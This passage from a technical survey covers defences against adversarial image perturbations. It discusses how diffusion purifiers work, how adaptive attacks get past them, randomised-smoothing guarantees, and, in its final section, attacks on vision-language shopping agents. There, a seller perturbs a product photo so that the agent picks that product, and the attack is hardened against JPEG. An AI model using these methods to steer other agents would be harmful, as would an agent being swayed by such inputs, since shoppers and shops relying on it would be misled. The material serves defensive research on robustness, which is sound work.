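The first bracket is the detail that the purifier would have changed without any attack. The second is what remains of the perturbation. Liu and Wei measured both effects with random changes of typical length 1.00. The purified images lay 0.24 from their common centre when they kept the purifier's random draws fixed, and 3.28 when they let the draws vary. The purifier therefore shrinks a small change to about a quarter of its length, but also adds a random change about 14 times as long as what remains.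 This random change does limited harm to classification, as accuracy on clean images fell from about 95 to 86 per cent.

### When the attacker knows the random draws

Researchers can measure how much protection comes from randomness by telling the attacker exactly which noise the purifier will use. Liu and Wei did this, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The table gives the second team's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In every row, the attacker computes gradients through the purifier and classifier together, averaging over any noise draws it doesn't know.

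| Random draws that the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Fresh noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Knowing only the initial noise hardly helps an attacker, because the fresh noise added during denoising still makes the output unpredictable. An attacker who knows both the initial and the fresh noise can remove nearly two thirds of the robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tested a purifier using DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from randomness and that diffusion purifiers are poor at removing perturbations.

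Liu and Wei found a similar drop. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9 per cent under PGD when the attacker didn't know the draws, 59.3 per cent when the attacker averaged over draws, and 23.7 per cent when the attacker knew them. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it fell from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent. The ImageNet attack computed gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, so a better attack would probably have lowered the last figure.

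These results conflict less with the idea that noise drowns the perturbation than Liu and colleagues suggest. Noise hides a perturbation only from someone who does not know the noise. If the attacker knows n, adding it shifts the image by a fixed amount, and the clean and perturbed versions still differ by exactly √a · d. The test therefore removes the drowning effect along with the randomness, and measures only what the denoiser achieves as a fixed function.

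The two teams disagree about whether randomness provides real protection. Liu and Wei call the effect gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes good attacks hard to find without making them rare. Liu and colleagues argue that no single perturbation direction works well for all random draws. In one experiment, they averaged the attacker's gradients over 128 possible sets of draws. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set. However, they used only one FGSM step, so a longer search might have found a perturbation that worked better across all the sets.

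How much the purifier's randomness protects against an attack depends partly on how people use the system. It offers real protection if the random draws stay secret and the attacker has only one attempt. The protection is weaker if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, since each attempt gets new draws. Randomness can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and *DiffBreak* (2024) found that taking a majority vote over several purified copies improved robustness somewhat.

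### Every draw makes a different model

With a random purifier, each set of draws gives the attacker a different combined model to fool. Liu and Wei therefore describe an attack made without knowing the draws as a transfer attack. When they computed PGD perturbations for one set of draws and tested them on another, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4 per cent. The average cosine between perturbations computed for two different sets was 0.08, close to the 0.1 assumed in the linear example of transfer. Averaging over draws produced a perturbation whose cosine with the best one for the final set was higher, at 0.17.

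A diffusion purifier draws new random noise for each image, so the purifier and classifier together act as a different model each time, even though their weights never change. A perturbation that works with one noise draw may fail with another, just as it may fail to transfer between separately trained models. Even an attacker who has all the weights must fool this combined model without knowing the noise in advance.

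Liu and Wei also examined the shape of the region where a perturbation succeeds. On a bare CIFAR-10 classifier, they gradually rotated random perturbations towards a successful one of the same length. Accuracy usually dropped sharply once the angle became small enough, as it would if the successful directions formed a cap around the best one. For the purifier with a given set of draws, attacks that lined up better with the best direction did more damage. But none of their attacks with unknown draws had an average cosine above about 0.2, so a wide gap separates them from the attack with known draws.

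### What the denoiser removes

The robust accuracy that survives when the attacker knows the draws comes from the denoiser shrinking the perturbation. Liu and Wei call the fraction of a small random change that remains the compression rate:

compression rate = |purified (x + d) − purified x| / |d|.

If the compression rate is 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 should affect the classifier about as much as one of 1.8/255 would without a purifier. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on each purified clean image, then used the compression rate to predict how many images would withstand the attack. The table compares their predictions with PGD results on CIFAR-10.

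| Purifier, with known draws | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard denoising (DDPM) | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Same, without the initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| No fresh noise during denoising (DDIM) | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good, considering that they need no gradients through the purifier. The middle row is a problem for the original account of DiffPure, because skipping the initial noise made the purifier more robust to an attacker who knew the random draws, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The noising step shrinks a perturbation by at most 10 per cent, equally in all directions. Nearly all the compression happens during denoising.

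A simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose that natural images vary along some direction in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the noise has standard deviation v after the purifier undoes the initial shrinking. An ideal purifier with standard denoising multiplies a perturbation along that direction by

s² / (s² + v²).

Without fresh noise, as in DDIM, the factor is the square root of this. DiffPure's v for CIFAR-10 is about 0.17. In a direction where natural images vary by 0.05, standard denoising keeps 8 per cent of the perturbation and DDIM keeps 29 per cent. Where natural images vary by 1, both keep more than 97 per cent. This would explain why DDIM compresses less in the table. The purifier therefore acts like a learned filter that removes changes that are unusual in natural images and preserves common ones.

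Liu and Wei reach the same conclusion from a more general analysis. Perturbations that exploit useful features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues describe, may therefore survive if those features vary enough between natural images. But Liu and Wei checked the analysis by tracking random changes, whereas an attacker will look for directions that the purifier compresses least. This may be why the predictions for the first two purifiers are a little too high. The relation is also less certain on ImageNet, where it predicts about 42 per cent for one diffusion purifier, compared with 29.5 per cent measured with known draws. Differences between the set-ups may explain some of the gap.

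Training can improve the denoiser's own contribution. Liu and colleagues continued training a diffusion model on images containing both random noise and perturbations that fooled a classifier after denoising. Robust accuracy rose from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent with unknown draws, and also rose with known draws. Training on perturbations chosen to increase pixel error did not help. Accuracy with unknown draws was then 47.0 per cent, which fits what Liao and colleagues found with pixel-trained denoisers. The improved purifier also helped classifiers that were not used in its training.

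### Response maps

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 paper by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, looks at individual pixels. The researchers purified an image, then added five different patterns of random noise to it and purified each version. They repeated every purification ten times with new draws and averaged the results. They then sorted the pixel values into three groups:

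- purified, where the output hardly changed
- smooth, where it always changed in the same direction, whether the noise had raised or lowered the value
- sensitive, which covers all other responses

Smooth locations outnumbered purified ones, so the researchers conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation. The maps also showed that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, while blur and JPEG stay close to the input. This agrees with Liu and Wei's finding that the purifier moves clean and perturbed images by similar amounts.

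The smooth group may be partly an artifact of the method, because all five comparisons use the same purified image as their baseline. Ten runs may not average out the purifier's randomness, and any chance error left in the baseline shifts all five responses in the same direction. If the six averages differed only by chance, the baseline would be the highest or lowest of them a third of the time. The maps are better evidence that diffusion purifiers redraw images than that they push perturbations in a consistent direction. They also show the response to random noise, and purifiers may respond differently to adversarial perturbations.

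### When denoising amplifies a perturbation

Compression is an average over many directions and over the whole denoising process. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?*, an ICML 2026 paper, follows clean and perturbed images through the process with the same random draws. The two move apart during the early denoising steps and come partly back together near the end. Perturbations inserted early in denoising tended to affect the output more than those inserted later.

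This is hard to reconcile with a purifier that steadily shrinks every difference, because an early perturbation would pass through more shrinking steps and should have less effect. Liu and Wei found that random changes shrank from the start of denoising, so the disagreement is about the early steps in particular. The ICML paper studies a different, score-based purifier, and the paper's adversarial perturbations may point in directions that denoising expands.

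A denoiser can shrink a perturbation or amplify it. Suppose there are only two natural images, at −1 and +1 on a line, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate of the original from a noisy value z is tanh(4z). Near z = 1, denoising shrinks a small difference to about half a per cent of its size, because the original is almost certainly +1. Near z = 0, it makes the difference four times as large, because the two images are about equally likely and a small change in z shifts the estimate towards one of them. An attack that brings a noisy image close to such a midpoint can use the denoiser to move it the rest of the way towards the wrong image.

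In another experiment in the ICML paper, damping the early steps changed the balance between preserving clean images and recovering perturbed ones, so the early steps seem to matter for both.

### Recognising, drowning or no longer fitting

A diffusion purifier shrinks random and adversarial changes alike if they look unnatural, and can preserve an attack that looks natural. None of these experiments suggests that it detects that a perturbation is an attack. Drowning the perturbation in noise contributes while the attacker doesn't know the random draws, but the largest measured effect comes from changing the model that the attacker has to fool.

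The studies of known draws test attackers who compute gradients through the purifier, so they provide little evidence about perturbations made for the bare classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this simpler case. With DiffPure in front of it, a ResNet-50 misclassified 4.8 per cent of clean ImageNet images and 6.0 per cent of images carrying PGD perturbations of 4/255 computed on the ResNet-50 alone, so the purifier removed almost all of the attack's effect.

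Shortening the perturbation probably doesn't fully explain this. Liu and Wei measured a compression rate of 0.147 for a diffusion purifier on ImageNet, which would reduce a budget of 4/255 to about 0.6/255. By their measurements, a perturbation of that size in a well-chosen direction would still fool a ResNet-50 without a purifier on more than a third of the images it normally classifies correctly. The perturbation that remains after purification must therefore point in a less effective direction. The denoiser seems to turn it away from the directions that matter to the classifier as well as shortening it, which fits Rossolini's results with diluted PGD perturbations.

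## Attackers who know the purifier, and guarantees that hold against them

An adaptive attack usually needs a gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. Many purifiers looked strong because the attacks in their designers' tests had no usable gradient. Their robust accuracy usually fell sharply once other researchers supplied one.

### Missing and random gradients

Let g be the purifier, f the classifier and z = g(x) the purified image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the combined system's loss is

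∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y),

where J is a table of slopes that relates each value of the purified image to each value of the input. If J is useless, so is the attack. A purifier that rounds pixel values is flat between its thresholds, so every slope is zero and PGD stands still, even when a slightly larger change would cross a threshold. With a random purifier, J changes at every draw. A diffusion purifier may run its network hundreds of times, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics cards have. All of these are forms of gradient masking, and PGD finds few errors whether or not there are any nearby.

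An attacker can often get round a purifier by computing the gradient through a smooth stand-in for it, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such methods to re-test nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The image transformations of Chuan Guo and colleagues were among the six. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences and got round all of them, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

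Compression gives a clear example of masking. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several compression methods in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural networks that compress and restore images, and CRDR has a setting for how realistic the restored image should look. They also trained a separate network, the stand-in, to imitate each method.

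| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Attack that ignores the purifier | Attack through the purifier's gradient | Attack through a stand-in's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

The attack through Hyperprior's gradient did no damage, while the attack that didn't account for Hyperprior did a lot. More knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so this result suggests that the gradient is broken. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, accuracy stayed about the same. JPEG shows the more usual pattern. It stops most of the attack that doesn't account for it but very little of the attack that does, which reduced accuracy to 0.3 per cent when run for 400 steps instead of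 ten.

Adaptive attacks do not always regain this much of their success. Tae and Lee re-optimised their robot patch with JPEG compression inside the attack. At quality 50, this raised the patch's success rate from 2 to 28.7 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent without compression. Part of the remaining gap may be real protection. In the linear example, the filter also halved the effect of the best attack by someone who knew about it. But Tae and Lee report only one quality setting and one adaptive attack, and a stronger attack might close more of the gap, as the extra steps did for JPEG on ImageNet. Their conclusion that JPEG is a simple mitigation, not a general defence against adaptive attacks, seems about right.

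### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) studied attackers who know that there is a purifier but not which one. They began with attacks that don't take a purifier into account and are tuned to find the shortest perturbation that works. Compression, rounding and random noise all restored accuracy to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 94 and 76 per cent on clean images. The best setting of each purifier changed the image by about the same amount, so the size of the change seemed to matter more than its kind. This makes sense because the shortest perturbations end just past the decision boundary and are easy to undo.

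They then computed attacks against one purifier and tested them on others, using the same ResNet-18 classifier after each purifier. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

| Purifier the attacker prepared for | Frequency compression | Colour rounding | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| Frequency compression | 0.2% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
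| Colour rounding | 3.9% | 0.7% | 47.3% | 62.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.5% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Laplace noise | 3.1% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 46.7% |

This is a transfer matrix with purifiers in place of classifiers, and it is just as asymmetric. Attacks prepared for frequency compression, a weak purifier, hardly transferred to the others. Attacks prepared for Laplace noise, which Dziedzic and Krishnan chose as a particularly strong disturbance, transferred to all the others. They even did more damage against Gaussian noise than attacks prepared for it. For an attacker, preparing for a strong purifier apparently matters more than preparing for the one actually in use.

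One reason may be that every usable purifier has to keep the content of the image, so any two let through perturbations in many of the same directions. The length of the perturbations probably matters too, since the table does not control for it and an attack that has to survive strong noise will tend to end further from the original image. These attackers also took only a single adaptive step. With no limit on the number of steps, accuracy fell to zero.

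### Better gradients for diffusion purifiers

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with adaptive attacks. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves the denoising equations a second time in the opposite direction. This saves memory, but numerical errors can build up. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead attacked a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, to compute its gradient directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 74.4 to 46.8 per cent.

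The choice of attack affected measured accuracy about as much as the gradient did. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, left DiffPure at 63.6 per cent accuracy, while PGD with gradients computed as if the purifier left its input unchanged left it at 81.5 per cent. Across four reasonable-looking attacks with the same budget, the same purifier's accuracy ranged from 47 to 81 per cent. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the new attack left accuracy at 38.7 per cent. The accuracy of DISCO, a learned denoiser that is not a diffusion model, fell from 47.2 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10.

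Lee and Kim also found that a feature of a purifier can help on clean images but hurt under attack. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output to stay similar to the input. With the strongest version of this steering, clean accuracy rose from 87.7 to 93.8 per cent, but robust accuracy fell from 38.4 to 6.9 per cent, evidently because staying close to the input also keeps more of the perturbation. Under the attack that treated the purifier as changing nothing, robust accuracy was about 75 per cent in both cases, so that attack did not reveal the fall.

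Lee and Kim proposed a purifier with eight rounds of purification that start with little noise and end with more. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.8 per cent, below the 66.0 per cent of an adversarially trained network of the same size. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure. In their own small test at 8/255, they report, its accuracy fell to around 20 per cent.

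Combining purification with adversarial training did not help either. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0 to 58.2 per cent. Räber and colleagues found that realistic compression also lowered the accuracy of eleven leading robust classifiers. Such classifiers already tolerate small perturbations, but the purifier makes much larger changes that they were not trained on.

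Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, argued that the gradient fades as it passes back through the many denoising steps. They added a second goal at intermediate steps, pushing the partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same point in the schedule. Compared with the best earlier attacks, this lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by more than 10 on ImageNet at 4/255.

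### One purification or several

The results of these tests are random, but most earlier tests purified the final attacked image only once and checked the answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. They count an image as robust only if the classifier is right after every one of several purifications. They also criticise averaging gradients over all random draws, because they think the draws that are hard to fool contribute misleading directions. Their attack therefore concentrates on the draws that are easy to fool.

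In *DiffBreak*, Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu use the stricter count and report faults in the gradient code of earlier attacks. For example, rounding errors could make the backward calculation call the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times from the forward one. Many attacks also averaged over too few draws. The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same type of classifier. The second and third rows are *DiffHammer* figures quoted in *DiffBreak*.

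| Attack | An image counts as robust if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, PGD | one purification is right | 51.1% |
| *DiffHammer*, standard PGD | all ten are right | 36.9% |
| *DiffHammer*, its own attack | all ten are right | 22.7% |
| *DiffBreak*, AutoAttack with corrected gradients | all ten are right | 17.2% |
| *DiffBreak*, *DiffHammer*'s attack with corrected gradients | all ten are right | 10.2% |
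| *DiffBreak*, AutoAttack with corrected gradients | the majority of ten are right | 39.5% |

The drop from 51 to 17 per cent mixes better gradients with a harder test. Suppose each purification of an attacked image goes wrong with probability q, independently of the others. At least one of ten then goes wrong with probability

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰,

which is already 83 per cent when q is 0.16. A purifier that gets each attempt right 84 per cent of the time would score about 17 per cent on this test. *DiffBreak* also repeats the check at every step of the attack and stops at the first success, so a stubborn image can face far more than ten draws.

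Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy against an attacker with a single attempt have hardly changed since 2023. With one purification, corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, *DiffBreak* reports 48.1 per cent, close to Lee and Kim's 46.8 and Liu and colleagues' 47.3. The right number of attempts to test depends on the system. Testing with ten attempts suits a login check that blocks a user after ten failures. A spam filter may allow unlimited attempts, in which case even a small error rate per attempt is too high.

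A majority vote over several purified copies removes much of the benefit an attacker gets from trying again. It raised robust accuracy from 17.2 to 39.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 12.1 to 29.7 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255 with eight copies and a convolutional classifier. The attack still flipped most of the votes on most images, so lucky random draws explain only part of its success.

The largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original paper reported 92.7 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its attack did not compute a meaningful gradient through the guidance, which is the only way the input affects the output. Under an attack that did, robust accuracy was 25.8 per cent by majority vote and 2.7 per cent if all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly.

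### Steering the denoiser

*DiffBreak* (Kassis et al.) argues that an adaptive attack on a diffusion purifier mainly targets the denoiser, which is itself a neural network with exploitable faults. Each denoising step's output depends on the image it receives, so an attacker who computes gradients back through every step can choose the input changes that make the denoiser most likely to produce an image the classifier gets wrong. This account differs from the common description of a purifier as a projection that moves any input to the nearest natural images, and that an attack has to get past.

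They state this as a theorem in which the attack optimises the denoiser's parameters along the whole path. This wording makes the result sound stronger than it is, because the attacker never alters the network's weights. The parameters in the theorem only express how the denoiser's behaviour depends on the input. The theorem implies that nothing in the purifier's design forces its output for an attacked image to be safe. Experiments are needed to determine how far an attacker can steer the denoiser within a given budget.

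The experiments are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. If accurate gradients already steer the denoiser, the strategies added by DiffAttack and DiffHammer should help little, and under majority voting on CIFAR-10 all three attacks left DiffPure with 38 to 40 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffAttack's extra goal made the attack weaker by 9 points. DiffHammer did better when all ten purifications had to be classified correctly. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, though this one amounts to 18 of their 256 images. None of these accuracy figures can distinguish an attack that steers the denoiser from one whose perturbation merely survives it. The earlier example of two natural images at −1 and +1, where denoising amplifies a small difference near the midpoint, shows that steering is at least possible.

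Their last attack makes smooth changes, in which neighbouring pixels change together. It limits LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network's responses, to 0.05 instead of using a pixel budget. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting to about 3 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 128 copies per image, and to zero on ImageNet. Adversarial training gave no protection, and one adversarially trained classifier scored 0.8 per cent on images purified by DiffPure.

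These figures aren't comparable with the 39.5 per cent, because the attack may change individual pixels by more than 8/255. But they show that smooth changes are especially hard for a diffusion purifier to remove, as we would expect from a denoiser that preserves common kinds of variation in natural images.

### Newer purifiers

The best results since then come from purifiers that adjust the image in many small rounds. In each round, the purifier of Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adds noise to the image at two or three levels and denoises each version. The heavily noised version loses more of the perturbation but also more of the detail. With two levels, TARO moves the image towards

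u(coarse) + γ · [u(fine) − u(coarse)],

where u(coarse) comes from the heavily noised version, u(fine) from the lightly noised one, and γ sets how much detail to put back. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 74 per cent at γ = 0.5, peaked at 87 per cent at γ = 1.5 and fell to 56 per cent at γ = 3.

TARO's best headline figure is 88.6 per cent at 8/255, but it was measured with an attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas computed the gradient through all the rounds and used AutoAttack on 128 images, the plain two-level version scored 71.1 per cent. A hybrid that adds a model of perturbations, trained on examples of attacks, scored 87.5 per cent. The hybrid also withstood *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack on 90 per cent of 64 images, while a version of DiffPure scored zero against that attack. Wesego and Rooshenas don't report testing the plain version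 against it.

Even 71 per cent is well above DiffPure's score. But the plain version lost 17 points when the attack used a better gradient, and the older purifiers began to decline in the same way. AutoAttack was also the weaker of the two main attacks in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, and the headline test averaged the defender's answer over 20 draws, whereas *DiffBreak* would count a single failure against the defence. The hybrid is the more interesting result because it withstood a kind of attack that had defeated DiffPure.

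Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) used much more noise in *NADD*, with a correction that keeps the result near the input. They report 44.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, about two points above the best earlier purifier. NADD takes 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier on the same hardware. Its short denoising process also makes it practical to compute the whole gradient when testing the defence.

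Räber and colleagues think realism makes a purifier hard to attack. A realistic compressor fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, which keeps the image looking natural and may cover the perturbation. After 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, CRDR kept 19.2 per cent accuracy with high realism and 7.7 per cent with low realism. CRDR is deterministic, so randomness can't explain the difference.

Part of the difference exists even without an attack, because high realism also gave better clean accuracy, 62 per cent against 46. Under attack, CRDR kept 31 per cent of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17 per cent with low. With high realism, accuracy under attack was 36 per cent after ten attack steps and 21 per cent after 100, and then nearly levelled off. Liu and Wei's results also count against realism as a full explanation, since one of their diffusion purifiers became much more robust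 as its images became slightly less natural by the usual score.

### A guarantee for every short perturbation

A robust accuracy figure is only as good as the attack behind it. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, gives a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. The smoothed classifier, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines it, returns the class that the original classifier gives most often when the image carries random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. If a share p of noisy copies gets that class, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

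R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A perturbation d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by its length |d|. For a given p, the worst arrangement puts every other class behind a flat boundary at right angles to d. This boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, so after the move the share of copies with the original class is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |d|/σ).

The probability stays above one half until |d| reaches R, and no other arrangement of the classes gives a lower probability. Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with an error rate of 1 − p, to estimate the distance to the original classifier's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a minimum distance, whatever the shape of the boundary.

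With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. No perturbation within that distance can change the answer, including a smooth one, a natural-looking one or one that an attacker computed with full knowledge of the system. This holds whether the perturbation is specific to one model or works on all of them.

The radius of 0.64 is much smaller than 1.74, the length of the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows in a 32 × 32 colour image. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 3/255. A radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require the classifier to be right on 99.975 per cent of noisy copies. More noise raises R for a given p, but it also hides the image content, which lowers p.

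Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from samples. To confirm with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 99.975 per cent, the classifier would have to label about 27,000 noisy copies without a mistake. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per image. Sampling also leaves a small chance that the guarantee is false. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false guarantees below 0.1 per cent, but argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses. It instead pursues deterministic guarantees, using networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input.

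### Denoisers inside the guarantee

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so smoothing them gives a low p and a small radius. One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. Another is denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020. It puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smooths the two together. The guarantee still holds because its proof works for any function applied after the noise.

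Here the denoiser only has to help the classifier answer correctly under random noise, which denoisers are trained to remove. Unlike in DiffPure, it doesn't have to remove the adversarial perturbation. An attacker may still steer the denoiser, but a perturbation within the certified radius can't change the majority class.

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a single step of a diffusion model as the denoiser. They reached a certified accuracy of 71 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which is the share of images that the smoothed classifier got right and was guaranteed to keep getting right under any perturbation of length up to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49 per cent at the same radius in 2019. But changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, and a radius of 0.5 covers uniform changes of only about a third of one brightness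 step.

DiffPure adds noise and then denoises, so a large enough vote over its outputs would also carry a guarantee. At its usual setting for CIFAR-10, the noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Even if 100,000 purified copies all agreed, the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.6, while PGD perturbations at 8/255 have an average length of 1.08. *DiffBreak*'s votes of ten copies would give a far smaller radius. A better denoiser would not help, because the noise is too weak to guarantee anything at the usual budget.

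Recent work has sped up certification more clearly than it has enlarged the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise spreads through a simplified, locally linear version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. Some of its comparisons use the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. In those comparisons, the best earlier method certified 69.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at 3. These radii are small compared with a change of 8/255 to every value, which has an l1 size of 96.

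Smoothing also needs a fixed list of classes to vote on. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* describes it as a technique designed for classification. A model that answers in free text may word the same answer differently for each noisy copy.

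## Applied systems: web agents and protected images

An attacker can adapt a perturbation only to purifiers that already exist when the perturbation is finalized. Sellers in an online shop can usually adapt because they can replace a product photo at any time. A seller who learns which purifier a shopping agent uses can compute a new perturbation against it. Artists who perturb their pictures to stop image generators from imitating them lack this advantage, because anyone who downloads a published picture can choose a purifier afterwards.

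### A seller's attack on a shopping agent

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Dominik Seip and Matthias Hein describe PRAC, an attack by a dishonest seller in an otherwise honest shop. A web agent sees a screenshot of five products and chooses one. The seller controls only one product photo and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but doesn't know where on the page the photo will appear or which products will surround it.

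PRAC works on the model's attention weights, which set how strongly each word of the output draws on each part of the screenshot. For the words in which the agent explains its choice, the attack raises

log(attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole screenshot),

averaged over all five positions and over changing sets of competing products. With an agent built on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, the agent chose the seller's product 93.3 per cent of the time. Without a perturbation it did so about 20 per cent of the time, as expected for one product in five.

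The perturbations are specific to a family of models. They worked about as well on three of four fine-tuned versions of the attacked models as on the originals, but much less well on the fourth. A photo optimised on three open models together had almost no effect on two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. A company that builds its agent on an open model is still vulnerable, because the seller can download the same model.

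JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3 to 21.6 per cent, which is close to chance. When Seip and Hein included a smooth approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the rate rose to 53.3 per cent. Success rose less on the other three models, from 19–28 per cent to 32–45 per cent. Across the four models, the new perturbations recovered 17 to 44 per cent of the success rate lost to JPEG.

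### A diffusion purifier in front of the agent

Seip and Hein did not test a diffusion purifier, which they expected to be too slow for an agent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using an evaluation method they call AgenticPure. Their simulated shop page is 960 × 540 pixels. It has a search box containing a product name, above five cards that each show a photo, a price and a rating. The agent, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, has to pick the card that matches the search. The attacker perturbs the photo on one of the wrong cards to make the agent pick it instead.

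The main tests use a budget of 64/255, eight times PRAC's. People can see perturbations this large, but two annotators still recognised the perturbed products at least as often as clean ones. The attacker knows the agent's model but not the purifier. Because shops process the photos that sellers upload, the attacker applies random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur during optimisation to make the perturbation more robust. Without a purifier, these perturbations made the agent pick the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

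The main purifier is a faster version of Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion method that adds more noise where the model's attention is highest. Lin and colleagues cut the denoising steps from 200 to four and ran the purifier on overlapping tiles of the page. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points.

Heavier filtering usually removes more of an attack but also damages clean pages more, so a fair comparison has to hold that damage fixed. For each simple filter, Lin and colleagues chose the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most without exceeding a loss of 3.0 points. The chosen settings were JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits, and random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Robust accuracy against the hardened perturbations was 85.0 per cent with the diffusion purifier and at most 40.0 per cent with the filters. An agent without any purifier could have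 been right on at most 38 per cent of the pages, so the filters hardly helped.

With only 60 attacked pages, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 77 to 93 per cent for the diffusion purifier and 28 to 52 per cent for the best filters. The gap is still too large to be chance, and it held up in two further tests. On 273 new pages, with a larger set of perturbations, the purifier scored 83.2 per cent and the filters at most 44.0 per cent. With another agent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the purifier scored 78.3 per cent and the filters at most 28.3 per cent.

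These results look very different from PRAC's, where JPEG alone was enough. Lin and colleagues ran PRAC's attack on their own pages at 8/255. With the JPEG and blur settings from the PRAC paper, the agent was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time against PRAC's attack, but only 28 to 32 per cent of the time against the hardened perturbations. Some of that difference comes from the larger budget.

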